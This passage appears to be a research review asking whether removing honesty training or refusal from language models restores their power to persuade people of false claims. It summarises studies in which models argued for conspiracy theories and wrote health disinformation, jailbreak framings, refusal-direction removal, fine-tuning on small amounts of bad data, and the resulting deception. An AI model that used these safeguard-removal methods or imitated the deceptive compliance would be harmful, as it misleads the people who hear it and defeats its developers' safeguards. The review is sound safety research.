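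Either way, paltering (misleading with true statements) limits how much persuasiveness there is to recover. On these numbers, GPT-4o kept about two thirds of its persuasiveness while arguing its side almost entirely with true statements, so restoring its freedom to lie could add back only the remaining third.

### GPT-5.2 and three models that complied

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to hear one of four models argue for or against a theory the participant had chosen. The models ran with their developers' default safety settings, and the prompt again allowed them to invent evidence. Any restraint therefore had to come from the models or their developers' safeguards.

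| Model | Compliance rate when arguing for | Belief change when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False-claim share when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | +23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | +20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | +16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21.4% | −14.0 | larger than when arguing for | 3.6% |

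Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with version 3.1 partway through, so its row mixes two models.

Claude, Grok and Gemini moved people further towards the theories than GPT-4o had. They also wrote roughly 2,580 words per conversation, about twice as much as standard GPT-4o, and the typical chat lasted almost ten minutes instead of five or six. The newer models' larger effect may come from better arguments or just from longer conversations.

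The models that made more false claims were not more persuasive. Claude made the fewest of the three and had the largest effect, while Gemini had the smallest effect even though nearly nine in ten of its supporting claims were false. Gemini's effect was smaller partly because it complied less often. If its non-compliant conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, as they did in Study 3, its compliant ones must have raised belief by about 20 points. The same adjustment gives about 23 points for Grok and 24 for Claude, which narrows the gap but does not change the order. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer could not infer that a model is a weak persuader from its low share of false claims.

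When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear the case for it, about the same drop as when GPT-4o was told to debunk.

This restraint may not extend to every kind of falsehood. In the trivia experiments by Jones and colleagues, the earlier GPT-5 never abandoned its assigned answer in 702 conversations, even when that answer was false. OpenAI may have changed something between the two versions, or the models may play along with a false claim about billiard balls but correct one about vaccines or elections. Making that distinction would be sensible, but it would be narrower than honesty.

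### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have stripped GPT-5.2 of its honesty training and measured how far the resulting model moves people's beliefs. Such an experiment would be useful because it would avoid the main problem with GPT-4o, which had hardly any lost persuasion to recover.

If an unconstrained GPT-5.2 were about as persuasive as the other three models, it would raise belief by 16 to 23 points, which is 30 to 37 points above −14. That gap is the denominator of the recovery fraction, (S − H) / (U − H), so a one-point error in measuring the stripped model (S) would shift the result by only about 0.03.

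A rough calculation suggests that removing GPT-5.2's explicit refusals would have little effect by itself. The model refused in 15.6% of conversations. If a refusal leaves the listener's belief unchanged, and each one were replaced by an argument worth 20 points, about the average for the other three models, the overall result would rise by about 3 points, from −14 to −11. The model would still reduce belief in conspiracy theories on average. Most of its restraint came from the 62.5% of conversations in which it argued the other side, and it is unclear whether removing refusals would change those. The two behaviours might share a mechanism inside the model, in which case the calculation underestimates the effect of stripping.

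Readers of the recovery fraction would again have to account for the honest model arguing the other side. If U is 20, a stripped GPT-5.2 that only stopped debunking would already score about 0.41 (14/34).

The experimenters would also have to assign people from the same pool at random to the original and stripped versions, which Studies 1 and 2 did not do, because some people are much easier to persuade than others. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four studies, the estimated gap in belief change between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it was 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to move and 39.1 for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less. The gap also differed by theory, at 38.7 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for an Area 51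 cover-up. Two samples that differed slightly in any of these ways could easily produce results several points apart even if stripping had no effect.

### What people would post

Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat, because people can believe a theory privately without promoting it. They rated how likely they would be to share each post, from 0 to 100, but didn't have to publish anything. Five language models rated which side each post took. As a check, one researcher rated 150 posts by hand and agreed with the models about the side taken 87% of the time.

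Costello and colleagues counted people as willing to post in favour of the theory if their post supported it and their rating was above 50. After a debunking conversation, this share fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against the theory rose by 22.2. Bunking raised the share willing to post in favour by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, the share willing to post in favour fell by 20.8 points.

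The paper reports that debunking shifted posting 28 times as much as bunking did across everyone in the study. That ratio is so large mainly because GPT-5.2's debunking cancelled out the other models' bunking. A fairer comparison includes only conversations where the model did as instructed, and there the ratio was about three to one.

Costello and colleagues think people may be more cautious about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The difference was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved in the model's direction, so belief change alone doesn't explain it. However, the study measured stated intentions about imaginary posts, and people may be less careful with real ones.

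If the result holds up, the belief change recovered by stripping honesty training would overstate how much further a false claim spreads through the people who hear it. The result is less reassuring about someone who uses a stripped model to write and publish posts directly, since no reluctant person has to publish them.

### False health answers on instruction

In the conspiracy studies, the hidden prompt contained the instruction to mislead, and the participant supplied the topic. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, tested a similar arrangement with medical questions. They accessed five models through the interfaces that businesses use to build their own chatbots, and gave each one standing instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone. Users of such a chatbot cannot see these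 instructions (Cyprus Mail, *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information*, 2025).

The researchers asked each model ten questions twice. The questions, listed in The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information*, include whether vaccines are safe, how HIV spreads and whether garlic works better than antibiotics. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, some with fake references. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave false answers all 20 times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 of 20 times.

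The study did not establish what each model represented as true, but GPT-4o is unlikely to have believed that HIV is airborne. An instruction was apparently enough to override whatever honesty training four of the five models had, without fine-tuning or a disguised request. This is useful evidence about the models' willingness to mislead, but nobody measured whether a patient would have believed the answers. With only ten distinct questions, Claude's 40% could easily have been 20% or 60% on a different list.

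These models are also old now. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, tested six public chatbots in late November 2025. They sent each one 90 requests for health disinformation. They made a third of the requests directly, asked the chatbot to adopt a character in another third, and presented the rest as fiction. An answer counted as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

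| Chatbot | Direct (of 30) | Character (of 30) | Fiction (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Gemini never complied with direct requests for health disinformation, so on those requests alone it looked as safe as ChatGPT and Claude. When a simple jailbreak changed the framing, it always complied. The jailbreak fully recovered Gemini's willingness to produce disinformation, but how persuasive the results were is unknown.

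The two rows with no failures are encouraging, but they cover six well-known topics in English. A chatbot that failed on 1% of requests like these would still have about a 40% chance of showing no failures in 90 requests.

ChatGPT and Copilot run on closely related OpenAI models, yet ChatGPT produced no disinformation while Copilot produced it for two thirds of the requests. Copilot had rejected every direct request in a similar test in 2023, when it ran on GPT-4. The difference between the two products could come from the model version or from the instructions and filters each company puts around the model. A test of finished products cannot separate these causes, so it is hard to credit ChatGPT's result to the model's training. GPT-5.2's behaviour in Study 4 is better evidence that at least some of OpenAI's restraint is in the model, because that study tested it outside ChatGPT and with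 a prompt that encouraged lying.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no health disinformation, but a few months later Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations. The models and settings differed, and Anthropic may well train harder against false medical advice than against conspiracy theories about Area 51. Still, the results suggest that avoiding one kind of falsehood is weak evidence that a model will avoid another.

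Some open-weight models had very little resistance even before any honesty training was stripped. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly all the medical disinformation that the researchers requested. Stripping these models would have done little to make them spread more false health claims. The most resistant model in that comparison, a version of GPT-4o reached through Copilot, withstood four rounds of requests in only 15 of 50 cases.

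### Models released in 2026

Developers now test before release whether models will help mislead people, though they mostly test for influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to manipulate opinion with fake personas and fabricated content. In a 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of simulated influence-operation conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. On a separate set of election requests, some legitimate and some harmful, the models scored 100% and 99.8%, respectively. The scores on the simulated conversations are probably closer to what a determined user would experience, because those conversations imitate how a bad actor might proceed step by step.

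Later models have not improved steadily. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 on a new set of election conversations, according to its Anthropic system card. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was worse than Opus 5 at handling extended conversations about influence operations. Mythos 5.1, which wrote the moon-landing pieces described earlier, also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt helped. The same was true of Opus 5. Some of the restraint users see in Anthropic's own app therefore comes from the system prompt, much as GPT-4o's truthfulness did in Study 3, and a business that builds on the model without that prompt does not automatically get it.

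OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles difficult requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including requests for help with fraud or planning violent attacks. This doesn't show that Astra still tends to debunk claims it is told to promote, as GPT-5.2 did. GPT-4o, for example, refused every direct request for help with extreme acts in one test but still argued for such acts in most conversations.

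The closest thing to a stripped-model test in these documents is Anthropic's evaluation of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic tested a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5, which had reduced safety training, and found it more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. This is a reasonable way to find out what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. But the reported comparison is with other models. Testing whether stripping honesty training recovers persuasion for false claims would require comparing the ordinary Opus 5.5 with the helpful-only variant, with real people reading what each writes.

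## What removing refusal does to truthfulness

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theories it was told to promote far more often than it refused. If refusing and correcting falsehoods are separate mechanisms, removing its refusals would recover very little persuasion, with a recovery fraction of about 0.09 on the rough estimate above. If they are one mechanism, the fraction could be close to 1.

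OpenAI keeps GPT-5.2's weights private, so outside researchers have used smaller open-weight models to study how removing refusal affects truthfulness. They mostly find that refusal and truthfulness depend on two mechanisms that partly overlap. Removing refusal also seems to change how a model expresses doubt, even on a task it never refused.

### Truth as a direction

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word into a list of several thousand numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions. Some concepts correspond to directions in that space, and a point further along one of these directions represents the concept more strongly.

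To find a direction for truth, researchers give the model many simple statements, such as that a certain city is in a certain country. They record the model's internal activity for each one and subtract one average from the other:

truth direction = (average activity for true statements) − (average activity for false statements)

Suppose the model's activity consisted of two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction would be the difference between these averages, (4, 0), so only the first number would help tell true statements from false ones. A new statement at (4.5, 7) would look like one the model represents as true. Researchers can also add the direction to the model's activity while it runs. If the model then starts calling false statements true, the direction affects its answers as well as correlating with them.

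*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these directions in base models and their post-trained versions, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The truth direction was nearly the same before and after post-training. When used on the post-trained Llama, a probe built from the base model classified statements as true or false about as well as a probe built from the post-trained model, with gaps of less than four percentage points on six datasets. Adding the base model's truth direction also flipped the post-trained model's answers about as effectively as adding its own.

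Refusal also has a direction, but post-training changed it. Removing the Llama assistant's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction from the assistant cut them only to 95%.

The model seems to learn to represent truth during pretraining, while post-training changes how it refuses, so removing refusal probably doesn't erase its representation of a claim as false. The evidence is indirect, though, because Du and colleagues compared each direction across versions of a model but did not measure the truth direction again after removing refusal.

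### Representing the truth and telling it

A model's honesty depends on whether what it says matches what it represents internally, and post-training can change what it says without changing the representation much.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this with six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. On statements with and without negation, probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it. Post-training fixed those answers. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average, even though the models still contained the relevant information.

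In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages, while probe results on the texts themselves changed little. A small amount of training can therefore change a model's answers without much change to its internal representations.

The truth direction is also less universal than Du and colleagues' results on simple statements suggest. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or empirical facts, usually worked on others but failed on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting these lies in the base version of Llama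 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Post-training had moved the model's representation of sycophantic lying away from its representations of other kinds of lying.

Arguing for a conspiracy theory on request seems closer to sycophantic lying than to judging whether a sentence about a city is true, so the stable direction may not be the one that matters for persuasion. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that these directions also vary with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt.

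### Refusing because the model doesn't know

Some refusals are themselves honest, such as "I don't know".

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for signals of this kind just before a model starts its answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, one signal predicted whether the model would decline and another predicted whether its answer would be correct. On a set of factual questions, the correctness probe beat the best prediction from the question's wording by 24.9 percentage points. Its lead was still 20.8 points when Kazei excluded the questions that Llama declined, so the probe's advantage did not come only from detecting refusals.

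Both signals were weak in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B on these questions, and its correctness probe led by only 4.4 points. A larger Qwen model did about as badly, which suggests that size isn't the reason. Kazei suspects the reason is a stage of Llama's post-training that taught it to decline questions it tended to get wrong.

Suppressing the "don't know" signal in Qwen3-1.7B led it to give mostly wrong answers to questions it had originally declined. Of 30 such questions, it answered 23 incorrectly at the strongest setting and still declined five. Questions it had originally answered correctly stayed correct at least 93% of the time. Apparently, the model had been declining questions it couldn't answer correctly, and it guessed once it stopped declining. In a persuasive conversation, such guesses would raise the share of false claims even if the model were no more likely to lie.

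Kazei did not test whether "don't know" refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals, the usual target of refusal removal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues provide some evidence that the two kinds of refusal are partly separate in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). They compared eleven sets of requests that models decline, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. Each set had its own refusal direction, and some pairs of directions were almost unrelated.

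Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of incomplete, unanswerable and unsupported requests. In a pooled test, removing it turned fewer than 15% of refusals into answers in each of the three models, so its effect may be less consistent than the first result suggests. The eleven kinds of refusal also share a common core, and removing that core turned 70–87% of refusals into answers.

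A language model assigned disinformation, among other topics, to the shared features. If that labelling is right, a model's reluctance to write disinformation belongs largely to the part of refusal that is easiest to remove. Some of its readiness to admit ignorance might remain after the removal.

### Evidence that the two overlap

The best evidence against a clean separation between refusal and truthfulness is in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* by Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025). They shifted Llama 3 8B's internal activity away from false answers, and its refusals weakened. At the strongest setting, its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, while the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. A weaker shift had little effect on either. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information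 between words, contributed both to refusals and to false answers.

This is evidence of overlap, but it doesn't suggest that refusal protects truthfulness. If the same components support refusals and false answers, disabling them should, if anything, make the model more truthful. The overlap may also come partly from the test, because Mahmoud and colleagues derived their direction from wrong answers to TruthfulQA, and many of its questions resemble requests that models learn to refuse.

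### Why TruthfulQA can't settle it

The most direct evidence that removing refusal makes models less truthful also comes from TruthfulQA. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that removing refusal lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, while most other scores barely moved. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a larger drop of 7.1 points, which it interprets as a loss of truthfulness. Scores on three other benchmarks fell by at most one point.

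The TruthfulQA score can't confirm that interpretation, though it may be correct. The benchmark includes questions about conspiracies, misinformation and stereotypes, which safety training teaches models to treat warily. Removing that wariness would change the answers even if the model were no more willing to lie than before.

One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise. With refusal removed, the model answered that there was no definitive proof, then suggested reasons why governments might not admit the truth, such as fear of panic. It may still have represented the claim as false but gone along with the premise anyway, which would be a loss of honesty. It may have lost only the habit of challenging suspicious questions. Or the edit may have changed what it represented as true, which would be a loss of accuracy. TruthfulQA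 scores answers against the facts, not against what the model believes, so the answer would score lower in all three cases.

MASK checks a model's beliefs, but its score can fall just because the model stops refusing. A fairer test would run MASK's comparison before and after refusal removal, using only claims the original model would discuss. If the neutral answers stayed the same and more of the pressured answers contradicted them, the model would have become less honest. Neither of the studies that found lower TruthfulQA scores ran this test.

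But removing refusal also reduced the share of the model's summaries in the courts study that sanitised the source material, from 12.3% to 3.7%. The same training that makes a model decline harmful requests can make it tone down an unpleasant document, so removing refusal can make the model more faithful to the source.

### Fewer words of doubt

Removing refusal might also make a model sound more certain. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with a task unrelated to refusal. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each in its original form and with refusal removed, predicted whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall the following week. The four models made each prediction five times over 18 weeks of data, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused, so any change was a side effect of removing refusal.

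Each model also gave a confidence score from 0 to 1 and wrote a sentence arguing against its own decision. Fafuła counted the words in those sentences that expressed uncertainty or concession.

| | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessive words per 100 words, such as "although" | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Change in mean stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
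| Change in share of predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |

Both models used fewer words expressing uncertainty after refusal removal. Gemma's stated confidence fell very slightly, while the other model's rose. However, the share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Repeated attempts at the same prediction agreed more than 90% of the time in all four models, so Gemma's lower stated confidence did not make its decisions less consistent.

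Whether the models expressed less doubt overall depends on what counts as doubt. The combined count of the two kinds of words rose slightly for Gemma and fell for Qwen. Fafuła finalized the word list after collecting the data and treats the word counts as exploratory. The evidence for an increase in optimistic predictions is stronger, because Fafuła specified that test in advance.

The study has one author and tests one financial task, in Polish, on edited models from a single supplier. An earlier pilot suggested that removing refusal eliminated doubt altogether, but it compared badly matched versions of the models, and the cleaner experiment did not reproduce the result. The study is decent evidence that removing refusal also changes how a model expresses doubt, but weak evidence about what those changes would be in an argument about vaccines or the moon landing.

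### From directions to listeners

None of these studies measured persuasion. They used probes, benchmarks and stock predictions, and none asked people to rate their beliefs before and after talking to a model with its refusals removed. Any conclusion about persuasion is therefore inferred from how the models changed.

The safest inference is that removing refusal from a model that declines to argue for false claims should make it comply more often while leaving most of its knowledge of the facts in place. The model would then sometimes argue for claims it still represents as false, so it would be less honest even if it answered neutral questions as accurately as before. How much it persuaded people would depend on how well it argued, which removing refusal isn't meant to improve.

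The evidence tentatively suggests that removing refusal would recover only a little persuasion for false claims from models that argue the other side, as GPT-5.2 did. When Arditi and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3 70B without refusal for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it offered to help, then corrected the user and explained why the Earth is round. That is one answer from an old model, but it shows that a model can lose its refusals and keep correcting falsehoods. A good next test would be to remove refusal from the honesty-trained Qwen3-14B, which rebutted the flat-Earth arguments it was asked to list, and see whether it still did so.

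The change in tone could make the model somewhat more persuasive, since an argument with fewer hedges may sound more convincing. But a prompt can include an instruction to sound confident, as the one in the conspiracy experiments did, without any edit to the weights. Extra guesses from a model that no longer admits ignorance may not make it much more persuasive either, since the models that made the most false claims in those experiments were not the most persuasive.

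## Small amounts of training data that change a model's honesty

Refusal removal probably does little to a model that corrects falsehoods instead of refusing. Fine-tuning looks more suitable, because it can change what a model asserts as well as whether it answers. It may also need very little data. In one set of experiments, about a hundred bad examples lowered a model's honesty score on unrelated questions, although the results varied a lot between models and tests. Other researchers have used fine-tuning and jailbreaks to get true answers from models that their developers trained to give false ones.

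### Wrong answers in one subject, lies in another

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The first demonstration, in 2025, used insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 6,000 examples led an aligned model to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers framed the same code as material for a security course. The model was apparently learning what sort of character gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user, as well as how to write such code.

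*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, from October 2025, tested whether the effect extends to lying. The researchers fine-tuned open-weight models on 5,000 to 10,000 answers about programming, mathematics or medicine, with correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong versions of each set. They tested the models on three parts of MASK, the benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. In the "provided facts" part, for example, a model might be told that an investigation found harmful substances in a product, and then have to talk to customers about it.

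These are the paper's main results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the original model's scores added (higher is more honest):

| Training subject | Part of MASK | Original model | After correct answers | After wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Provided facts | 47.8 | 56.9 | 34.3 |
| Medicine | Provided facts | 47.8 | 55.1 | 38.0 |
| Programming | Disinformation | 48.0 | 71.2 | 36.8 |

The paper compares the last two columns, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the wrong answers. But this comparison makes the damage to the models look larger than it was, because training on correct answers raised all three scores. For programming, 23 points of the 34-point gap come from the gain after training on good code, and only 11 come from the loss after training on insecure code.

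Finance and law gave clearer results. Llama's score on provided facts fell from 47.8 to 15.0 after training on severely wrong financial answers, and to 11.7 after training on severely wrong legal ones. Two Qwen models' scores also dropped sharply after training on wrong answers in either subject, while training on correct answers in the same subjects raised every model's score.

The disinformation part of MASK is the closest to persuasion for false claims, but its results are much less consistent. Llama became more honest on it after training on wrong mathematics. The paper mentions this exception, but its detailed results contain larger ones. Training on severely wrong medical answers raised the honesty score on this part from 44.1 to 98.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.0 to 100 for Qwen3-32B.

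The style of the training data is the likely cause of these scores, because correct medical answers also raised them a lot (to 85.6 and 75.2). A model that has just learned to write short medical answers may no longer produce the propaganda article the prompt requests, and MASK doesn't count a missing article as a lie. So the dangerous medical advice probably didn't make the model perfectly honest.

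### How few bad examples it takes

A developer is unlikely to train a model entirely on wrong answers, but a few could end up in a large dataset. The researchers therefore mixed wrong medical answers into 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. They defined the percentage of bad data relative to the ordinary data, so 1% means about 100 bad examples.

With those 100 examples in its training data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25% lower on provided facts than the original model, and over 30% lower than a copy fine-tuned on the ordinary data alone. The original scored 58.8, so the 25% drop is about 15 points.

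For Llama, the paper's text gives a smaller fall of 8%, but its own detailed results disagree:

| Bad examples added | Provided facts | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 47.8 | 48.0 |
| None (ordinary data only) | 62.8 | 42.4 |
| 100 (1%) | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| 200 (2%) | 43.1 | 28.0 |
| 500 (5%) | 44.2 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 33.9 | 27.2 |
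| 3,000 (30%) | 35.8 | 28.8 |

After training on a mixture with 100 bad examples, Llama scored slightly higher on provided facts than the original model. Its score was still about 20% lower than that of the copy trained on ordinary data alone, because the ordinary data raised the score by more than the bad examples lowered it. The 8% figure may belong to the model trained with 500 bad examples, which scored 7.6% below the original.

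The effect looks stronger in the disinformation column, where 100 bad examples lowered the score from 42.4 to 28.8 and 3,000 lowered it no further. The scores move in steps of 0.8 points, which implies about 125 questions, so the drop amounts to 17 answers. That is probably too many to be chance, but the odd result at 1,000 examples shows how much these scores can vary.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data alone can also lower a model's honesty score. On the third part of MASK, which covers statistics, it cut Llama's score from 70.8 to 29.2. Adding 100 bad examples left the score at 29.2.

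The researchers also used DeceptionBench, a set of 180 scenarios that counts a model as deceptive when its written reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer contradicts that belief. Llama's deception rate showed no clear trend: it was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Qwen's rate rose steadily, from 18.9% with no bad data to 26.3% with 20%. But when the researchers repeated the Qwen experiment with a different set of ordinary examples, the rate was about 25% both with no bad data and with 20%, and lower in between.

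With 20% bad data, both models did about as well as before, or slightly better, on general knowledge and mathematics. A developer who checked only the usual benchmarks after fine-tuning would miss this damage.

Bad feedback may reduce a model's honesty as effectively as bad answers. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama on its highest-rated conversations with simulated users, some of whom rewarded answers that fitted their own biases. When only 5% of the users were biased, Llama's score on provided facts fell from 47.8 to 41.1. Real users might give quite different feedback.

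Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeat the 1% figure in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, where they state that 1–5% of bad data is enough to cause dishonesty across subjects and that reducing the share improves honesty only marginally. They work at the Shanghai laboratory that ran the original experiments, so this is not independent confirmation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides a better check on the general effect. In that paper, fine-tuning the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its MASK score from 56.3 to 46.2. The model was trained only on bad advice, so the result doesn't show how small a share of bad data would have been enough.

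### Getting true answers from censored models

Chinese developers train their models to censor some political subjects, and the models often give false answers about them. The models also sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the relevant knowledge. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to recover that knowledge in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*.

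The researchers started with 960 questions on twelve subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used ten to tune their methods and tested on the other 90. An uncensored OpenAI model supplied more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against, and a Google model verified the facts and graded the answers. The paper calls the grade, which runs from 0 to 100, an honesty score, but it measures accuracy and completeness, because the grader compares each answer with the facts, not with what the model believes.

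| | Qwen3-32B: accuracy | Qwen3-32B: answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored model | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Fine-tuning for honesty | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Refusal removal | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| Jailbreak: earlier truthful answers in the conversation | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Jailbreak: question outside the chat format | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |

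The uncensored OpenAI model scored 94 on the same questions, and 3.9% of its answers contained falsehoods. Every method in the table helped, but none came close to those results on these two models.

The best method for the smaller model was fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples that rewarded honesty about unrelated matters. Over ten attempts at each question, the original model got 26% of the facts right and the fine-tuned one 73%. The fine-tuning data covered none of the censored subjects, so the model must have learned those facts before fine-tuning.

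However, the models may have improved by picking up the habits of an uncensored assistant, along with or instead of a general tendency to tell the truth. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat answers also made them more accurate, but most of that benefit disappeared when Casademunt and colleagues used answers to the same questions from DeepSeek, another censored Chinese model.

Refusal removal almost eliminated refusals in both models, but the share of answers containing a falsehood fell in the larger model and rose by 12 percentage points in the smaller one. This is direct evidence that a model can stop refusing and still say false things its developer trained into it. The choice of questions also biased the test against refusal removal, because it favoured questions that produced falsehoods over ones that produced refusals.

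The jailbreaks worked much better on some larger models. Asking outside the chat format raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 15.3 to 82.6 and cut the share of its answers containing a falsehood from 37.6% to 5.6%. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy rose from 27.1 to 75.6. Neither improvement required changing the model's weights.

The models could also identify many of their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own answers but attributed them to another model, it sorted true from false with 86% accuracy (50% is chance), compared with 92% for the uncensored model. Its accuracy dropped to 75% when they asked directly about its last answer. The smaller model scored 34% on the direct question, worse than chance.

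These models are a useful natural example because a developer trained them to assert falsehoods and the knowledge survived. Restoring an honest model's ability to argue for falsehoods may be harder. The facts about Tiananmen Square were already in the pretraining data, and a fine-tuned model only had to report them. A persuasive case for a false claim needs suggestive details and answers to objections, which are harder to produce than a fact. But pretraining data also contain many arguments for false claims.

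### Models that stop admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning can make a model less honest even when the training data contains no false answers. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary factual questions. The model then became much worse at recognising unanswerable questions, and made up answers where it had previously said it didn't know.

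The fine-tuned model seemed to retain information about what it didn't know. Probes on its internal activity could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and so could probes that Shi and colleagues had built from the original model. Many of the unanswerable questions contain a false premise, so the probes may partly detect odd questions rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

Honesty recovered after only 60 steps of further training on examples of admitting ignorance. Shi and colleagues also developed a repair that restores the parts of the network most involved in honesty to roughly their earlier values. It used 256 examples and took under four minutes on one processor. The repair raised the average score for identifying unanswerable questions from 52 to 73 out of 100, while accuracy on the task the model had been fine-tuned for barely changed, from 30.7% to 30.3%.

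Examples in the prompt had helped recover knowledge from the censored Qwen3-32B, but when Shi and colleagues showed the fine-tuned model sample answers that expressed uncertainty, its average score fell from 52 to about 26. They think instruction training had weakened the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning left the knowledge in place in both cases, but an input that recovers it from one model may fail on another.

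### What the models still represent

In all three lines of work, training seems to have changed what the models said more than what they represented. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the general point that standard fine-tuning shapes a model's actions and not its beliefs. The evidence is indirect for Llama and Qwen after training on the wrong answers. Their falling MASK scores show that they contradicted their own neutral answers more often, but not whether their internal representations changed.

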